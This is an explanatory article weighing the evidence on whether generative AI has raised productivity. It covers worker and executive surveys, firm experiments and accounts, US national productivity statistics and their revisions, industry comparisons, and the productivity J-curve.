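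These tasks do not all add to output. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported new work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of it. A teacher who spends an hour looking for AI-written homework has less time for teaching, and the time savings that chatbot users report do not account for that lost time. Setting up AI tools, by contrast, may raise output later. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some employers are in the early trough of a productivity J-curve, when firms put time into a new technology before it raises their measured output.

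They also found that chatbot users changed occupation more often. By December 2024, users had increased their hours in their current occupation by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users, which means more of them had recently moved into it. The difference appeared only after ChatGPT's release and was clearest in IT support. It did not appear among teachers and accountants, who need years of formal education.

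Earnings of chatbot users who switched occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. Not all of this difference can be attributed to AI, because people often change occupation for better pay, and the comparison group isn't limited to people who switched without using a chatbot. Switching may also lead people to use chatbots, since newcomers to a job have more questions.

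### What executives report

Surveys of executives provide more direct evidence on output. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of their firms used AI, 89% of executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the past three years. The average reported gain was 0.29%. Executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years (2.3% among US executives), although 60% of all executives expected no effect.

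The three years before the survey cover almost exactly the period since ChatGPT's release. By late 2025, the time savings US workers reported implied a potential productivity gain of around 1.6%, if saved time converts to output at the same rate as in Bick and colleagues' first estimate. US executives reported a gain less than a fifth as large.

Part of this difference could come from how the question was asked. Yotzov and colleagues calculated the average by counting a small effect (under 5%) as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%. An executive whose firm had gained 0.5% therefore had to choose between no impact and an answer that counted as five times the true gain. If every firm that reported no impact had actually gained 0.5%, the average would have been about 0.7%. Executives may also have trouble noticing effects of this size. Their year-ahead forecasts of sales and employment have been accurate,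 but judging how much of last year's sales growth came from AI is much harder.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked nearly 750 financial executives at US companies how much AI had raised output per worker in 2025. Their answers averaged 1.8%. The executives also estimated how much AI had changed their firm's revenue and number of employees. Subtracting the change in employees from the change in revenue gives growth in revenue per worker of only 0.6%. For 2026, the executives expected a gain of 3.0% when asked directly, while their revenue and employment estimates implied 1.8%.

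What Baslandze and colleagues call an implied gain of 0.6% is based on executives' estimates of what AI did, not on company accounts. They think the gap arises mainly because better work takes time to bring in revenue, and they note that the revenue gain expected for 2026 matches the productivity gain perceived in 2025. That match depends on a forecast, and the executives may instead have overestimated the productivity gain, perhaps because faster work is easy to see even when it leads to no extra sales. The 0.6% is also at least twice what US executives told Yotzov and colleagues, who asked about three years instead of one. The two surveys were taken within weeks of each other, and neither is precise enough to establish how large the gain has been.

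### Why revenue per worker can mislead

Even accurate figures for revenue per worker can be a poor guide to productivity. Suppose a company has 100 employees, $20 million in revenue and $8 million in purchases from other businesses. It replaces ten employees with an AI service that costs $1 million a year, and its revenue stays the same. Revenue per worker rises by 11%. But value added (revenue minus purchases) falls from $12 million to $11 million, because the company now buys more of its production from other businesses. Value added per worker rises by only about 2%.

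Companies mostly rent AI. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, small firms expected to spend 64% of their AI budgets on subscriptions, services and training, and large firms 55%. Firms usually record these as running costs rather than capital. This is partly why the economists attribute only about 15% of the implied productivity gain to capital deepening. They attribute the rest to revenue-based total factor productivity (TFP), which they caution can include higher prices or savings on purchases as well as greater efficiency.

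Falling prices can also hide a real gain when output is measured by revenue. If translators complete twice as many pages with AI and competition halves the price per page, revenue per worker stays the same. Yotzov and colleagues asked about the "volume of sales" per employee, which executives could have understood as either units sold or money received.

A company can also raise its revenue by taking customers from its competitors, which adds nothing to the economy's output. In the May 2026 version of their paper, Baslandze and colleagues find that the implied gains are most strongly associated with better products and with reaching or serving customers more effectively. Better products can benefit customers, but some of the extra sales probably replace other firms' sales.

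### Evidence from sales and accounts

Experiments within a company do not depend on executives' guesses. Lu Fang, Zhe Yuan and colleagues, in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025), report randomised trials of seven uses of generative AI at a large online retailer in 2023 and 2024. AI raised sales by between zero and 16.3%, depending on how much it improved on what the retailer was already doing. Sales rose mainly because more visitors bought something. The retailer used the same labour and capital and charged the same prices with and without AI, so the economists count the extra sales as higher total factor productivity.

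These results show that generative AI can measurably raise a company's sales, but the largest figure is for one use of AI, not the whole business. Shoppers who bought more from this retailer may have bought less elsewhere. An online shop is an unusually good place to find such effects because it can change one step for some customers and count their purchases. Few of the executives in the surveys could test AI this way across their whole company.

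Company accounts cover many more kinds of business. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), Iñaki Aldasoro, Leonardo Gambacorta and colleagues linked a survey of more than 12,000 European and US firms to their accounts. They estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity at European firms by 4%, with no fall in employment. Firms that are already productive are more likely to adopt AI, so the economists used adoption by similar US firms to predict adoption in Europe. This works only if nothing besides AI was about to raise productivity more at European firms resembling the early US adopters than at other European firms.

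The 4% figure also covers AI in general, including older systems that do not generate text or images, and the gains were concentrated in medium-sized and large firms. The economists attribute the gains to capital deepening, so they may not reflect higher total factor productivity. An average across adopting firms cannot show how much of their growth came at the expense of firms without AI, while national productivity statistics include both groups.

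## Looking for the effect in national productivity statistics

US output per hour has grown faster since ChatGPT's release than it did in the decade before the pandemic. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Economists disagree about whether generative AI has contributed. They choose a baseline for the growth they would have expected without AI and measure the excess over it. They then split growth into total factor productivity and capital deepening, and test whether the industries that use AI most account for the faster growth.

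### Choosing a baseline

Bick, Blandin and Deming took the first two steps in their November 2025 update for the St. Louis Fed. Labour productivity grew by 1.43% a year from 2015 to 2019, and by 2.16% a year from the fourth quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025. Over those two and a half years the difference adds up to:

1.0216^2.5 − 1.0143^2.5 ≈ 1.055 − 1.036 = 0.019, or 1.9%

Their own figure, from unrounded data, is 1.89 percentage points. The 1.3% gain they had estimated from workers' reported time savings would make up about two-thirds of this excess.

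The result depends heavily on the baseline. The table shows the result with official averages for other periods, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

| Baseline period | Growth a year | Excess by mid-2025, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 1.43% | +1.9 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | +1.7 |
| Since 1947 | 2.1% | +0.2 |
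| 1990–2000 | 2.2% | −0.1 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7% | −1.4 |

None of these periods is obviously the right guide to what would have happened without AI. The late 2010s are the most recent normal years, but growth was unusually weak then and could have recovered without AI.

The measured growth rate also depends on the start date. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, puts growth at 2.7% a year from the beginning of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, compared with the St. Louis Fed's 2.16% for almost the same period. Part of the difference comes from newer data, but Batten also starts counting when growth began to accelerate, and any period chosen that way will show fast growth.

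The pickup looks less remarkable over a longer period. The official index implies that output per hour grew by roughly 1.5% a year from the end of 2019 to early 2023 and by about 2.6% a year from then to mid-2026. Over the whole period it grew by 2.1% a year, the same as its average since 1947.

### Ordinary swings and revisions

The time savings that workers reported up to mid-2026 imply a potential productivity gain of about 1.7% since ChatGPT's release, or roughly half a percentage point a year. Productivity growth often changes by more than that for temporary reasons. Within 2025, annualized quarterly growth ranged from −0.9% to 5.2%. Growth in the annual average fell from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.1% in 2025, a drop nearly twice as large as the expected AI effect.

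Averaging productivity growth over several years makes an effect easier to detect, but the improvement is slow. If growth typically differs from its trend by one percentage point in a single year, the deviations partly cancel out over four years, but the average will still typically be off by half a point. That is as large as the effect economists are looking for.

The productivity figures are also revised. In January 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated in an earlier edition of *Productivity and Costs* that output per hour had risen by 1.9% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. By August it had raised that estimate to 2.5%. Most of the change came in March, when the bureau lowered its count of hours worked from mid-2024 onwards but left its output figures unchanged, which raised measured output per hour (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

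Some revisions cancel each other out. The bureau first estimated growth in the first quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 0.8%, then cut it to 0.3% in June (Quartz, 2026) and raised it back to 0.8% in August.

The latest quarter's figure may also be revised. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, 2026, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*). At that point, the government estimated that GDP had grown 3.4% in the quarter (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Three weeks later, it raised that estimate to 4.3% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). If all the extra output came from businesses and hours stayed the same, the 3.6% would rise by about a point and the 2.1% annual figure by about 0.3 points, which is more than half of what AI might add in a year.

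### The dispute over 2025

Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the customer-support study, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI had begun to raise productivity. He estimated that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025.

His figure was close to the first official estimate. In March the bureau reported that output per hour in the fourth quarter of 2025 was 2.8% higher than a year before. By August it had lowered this to 2.5%, and growth in the annual average was only 2.1%. Whether 2025 was better than 2024 depends on the measure. Growth from fourth quarter to fourth quarter rose slightly, from 2.3% to 2.5%, but growth in the annual average slowed by almost a percentage point. By either measure, 2025 was a fairly good year but not a clear break from 2024.

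Splitting labor productivity growth into its sources further weakens the case for an AI effect. The bureau estimates that total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025, even though workers' reported time savings kept rising. AI could still have added to TFP in 2025 if growth would otherwise have been even lower. The 2025 rate was above the 2007–2019 average of 0.6% but below the 0.9% average since 1987. Capital deepening contributed 1.1 percentage points to labor productivity growth in 2024 and 0.9 in 2025, and changes in the age and education of the workforce contributed most of the rest.

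These estimates are also provisional. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first put 2024 TFP growth in the private business sector at 1.3%, then raised the estimate to 1.5% nine months later and to 1.6% by March 2026. For the most recent year, the bureau sorts capital into only six types, compared with 90 for earlier years.

Capital input grew by 2.7% in 2025, the same rate as in 2023 and 2024, so the data-centre boom had hardly affected the capital figures by then. That will probably change. Wiseman reports that investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in software at 9.6%. Capital deepening on this scale could raise output per hour by itself, so until the bureau publishes its TFP estimate for 2026, a high labour productivity figure will be weak evidence that AI has made firms more efficient.

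Ernie Tedeschi, a former chief economist at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, concluded in July 2026 that TFP growth had changed little. He also found that industries with high AI adoption were already ahead of the others before the pandemic. Carollo and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, similarly judge that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. They still expect AI's effects on productivity to be large and persistent eventually.

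The official data fit this reading better than Brynjolfsson's. They don't rule out an AI effect of half a percentage point a year, because TFP growth in 2024 and 2025 averaged about half a point more than in 2007–2019. But it was only about a quarter of a point above the average since 1987.

### Whether industries that use more AI have pulled ahead

Comparing industries avoids some of these problems, because a recession or a change in how the government counts hours often affects many industries at once. If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should have increased most in the industries that use AI most.

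Bick, Blandin and Deming found such a pattern in the same November 2025 update. For each additional percentage point of work time that an industry's workers said they saved, the industry's productivity growth was 2.7 percentage points higher relative to its pre-pandemic trend.

That slope is too large to come from the saved time alone. Saving 1% of hours should raise output by 1% at most, so the remaining 1.7 points or more must come from something else. Workers may underestimate their savings, or AI may improve their work in ways the time question doesn't measure. More likely, industries such as computing and professional services differ from the rest in other ways, for example in how much they invest in ordinary software, and their productivity would have grown faster anyway. The correlation therefore cannot be used to measure AI's effect, although it is compatible with one.

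At the Kansas City Fed, Nida Çakır Melek and Sydney Miller compared industries' productivity growth from late 2023 to mid-2025 with the share of their firms that reported using AI. Productivity grew about two percentage points a year faster in industries where that share was ten points higher. Differences in adoption accounted for 19% of the variation in productivity growth.

This slope is also implausibly steep. If an extra tenth of firms raises a whole industry's productivity by 2% a year, each of those firms must be gaining about 20% a year. Even if the Census Bureau's narrow survey question missed four out of five adopters, the gain per firm would still be 4% a year, more than twice what US financial executives reported for 2025. The comparison also uses each industry's recent growth without subtracting its earlier trend, so it counts fast growth that was already under way as an effect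 of AI.

In their second test, the economists checked whether adoption explains which industries accounted for the national pickup. It explained less than 3% of the variation in how much industries' contributions to aggregate growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose by more than the information sector's, although fewer manufacturers use AI. The pickup was also narrow. When the economists added up the industries' contributions from smallest to largest, the total stayed negative until they had included about 64% of the economy.

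TFP figures for individual industries do not clearly show an effect from AI either. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025), TFP rose in 13 of 21 major industries in 2024. It grew fastest in retail trade and agriculture, though farms are among the businesses least likely to use AI.

### How one sector changes the result

The most formal test comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates US GDP. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) used difference-in-differences on 61 private industries. They classed an industry as AI-intensive if its sector was in the top quarter for AI use in 2022. They then measured how growth in 2022 and 2023 differed from growth since 1998, and compared this difference between AI-intensive industries and the rest.

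TFP growth in the AI-intensive industries rose by 2.1 percentage points a year relative to the others, and labour productivity growth by 1.3 points. The first result is statistically significant at the 1% level and the second only at the 10% level. The averages behind them are revealing:

| Growth a year | 1998–2021 | 2022–2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity, AI-intensive industries | 2.9% | 3.0% | +0.1 |
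| Labour productivity, other industries | 1.2% | 0.0% | −1.2 |
| TFP, AI-intensive industries | 0.7% | 2.0% | +1.3 |
| TFP, other industries | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.9 |

Almost all of the labour productivity result comes from a slowdown in the other industries. Output per hour in the AI-intensive industries grew at nearly the same rate as before. The method assumes that these industries would have slowed similarly without AI, which is a strong assumption for two years when the economy was still recovering from the pandemic. The first column also supports Tedeschi's point, because the AI-intensive industries had been growing more than twice as fast as the rest since 1998.

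Highfill and Samuels then tried an alternative model, defining AI-intensive industries by their AI use in 2018. This changed only one sector in the AI-intensive group, replacing education with finance and insurance. The estimates fell to 0.9 points for TFP and 0.55 for labour productivity, and neither is statistically significant. Because swapping a single sector more than halves the estimate, the data cannot support a precise figure.

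The timing makes it hard to connect either model with generative AI in particular. ChatGPT came out late in the first of the two years, and the surveys of AI use in 2018 and 2022 mostly cover older technology such as speech recognition and sales forecasting. Highfill and Samuels describe their results as preliminary.

### Producing AI and using it

The most striking recent productivity growth is in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. Its output per worker rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector has averaged 7.7% a year since 2010, so the latest increase is about six percentage points above that average.

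The sector employs only 1.8% of workers but produces about 5% of GDP. Six extra percentage points of growth in the sector would add about 0.3 points to national productivity growth, a large part of any effect researchers could hope to find.

Much of this may come from selling AI rather than using it. If a company fills a new data centre with chips and rents them out, its output grows by far more than its workforce, so output per worker rises even if none of its customers becomes more productive. Within the information sector, the Kansas City Fed found that growth had shifted from broadcasting and telecommunications towards publishing and data processing. Carollo and colleagues add that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

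Gains from producing AI are real, but they are different from the gains from using it, which Bick and colleagues asked workers about. The information sector's figures also measure output per worker rather than TFP, so they include the effect of all the new equipment.

Highfill and Samuels recount that in the late 1990s and early 2000s, making information technology was the dominant source of US TFP growth, while economists found only limited evidence that using it had benefits beyond the investment itself. Researchers could separate the industries that made computers from those that used them. Highfill and Samuels do not attempt this for AI because the main AI producers also sell many other things. Their group of AI-intensive industries therefore includes both producers and users of AI, as does the Kansas City Fed's comparison. A simple improvement would be to repeat both tests without the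 information sector and computer services. If the correlation disappeared, there would be little sign in these data that AI had helped its users.

Real output is also hard to measure because statisticians have to decide how much of a price change reflects better quality. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because programs now include AI features. If statisticians count that rise as ordinary inflation, measured output leaves out an improvement that customers are paying for.

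### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, gives a more general reason why gains might not show up at first. To benefit from a major new technology, firms have to redesign jobs, train people and reorganise their data. National accounts record the hours spent on this work but mostly do not count the result as output.

Suppose a company's 100 employees each produce $100,000 a year. In the first year, ten of them stop their usual work to rebuild the company's order system around AI, and recorded output per worker drops to $90,000. In the second year, the ten return to their old jobs, and the new system raises output to $105,000 per worker. Recorded productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 17%, forming a J shape on a graph. These figures overstate the fall because they leave out the value of the new system, and they overstate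 the later gain because they ignore the investment that made it possible.

For the whole economy, the growth that official TFP figures miss is approximately:

missed growth ≈ (I ÷ Y) × growth of I − s × growth of K

I is unrecorded investment, Y is output, K is the stock of assets that the investment has built, and s is the share of income those assets earn. Early on, investment grows quickly from a low level and the first term is larger, so measured TFP growth is too low. Later the second term becomes larger, and measured TFP growth is too high.

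The formula implies that unrecorded investment hides productivity growth only while that investment is rising as a share of output. If firms spend a steady 1% of output on reorganising, recorded productivity is too low but can still grow at a normal rate.

Unrecorded investment would also have to take up all the time people saved to keep the potential 1.7% gain implied by workers' answers entirely out of the statistics. The Danish surveys suggest that few people were using their saved time this way by late 2024. AI had created no new tasks for most chatbot users, and only a minority of the new tasks involved fitting chatbots into existing work. The true amount of investment could be higher, because managers and IT departments outside the surveyed occupations would do some of the reorganisation.

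Official statistics record some of the spending on AI, such as data centres, software and research. They can also begin counting investment they once missed, as the United States did with software in 1999. Subscribing to a chatbot requires much less preparation than installing a factory's first computers did, so less investment may go unrecorded this time.

The J-curve could explain almost any result if its supporters never said when the gains should arrive, but several findings would count against it. Firms that reorganised around AI in 2023 should be among the first to show higher productivity. If they were still no better off than similar firms several years later, delay would be a poor explanation. Surveys of how companies spend their time and money could also show that they are investing too little in training and reorganisation to hide a gain of this size. Once that investment levels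 off, measured growth should recover without any change in how the statistics are compiled, and a failure to recover would also count against the J-curve. With computers, about 13 years passed between Robert Solow's 1987 remark that they had failed to show up in the productivity statistics and a consensus among economists that they had contributed significantly to growth.
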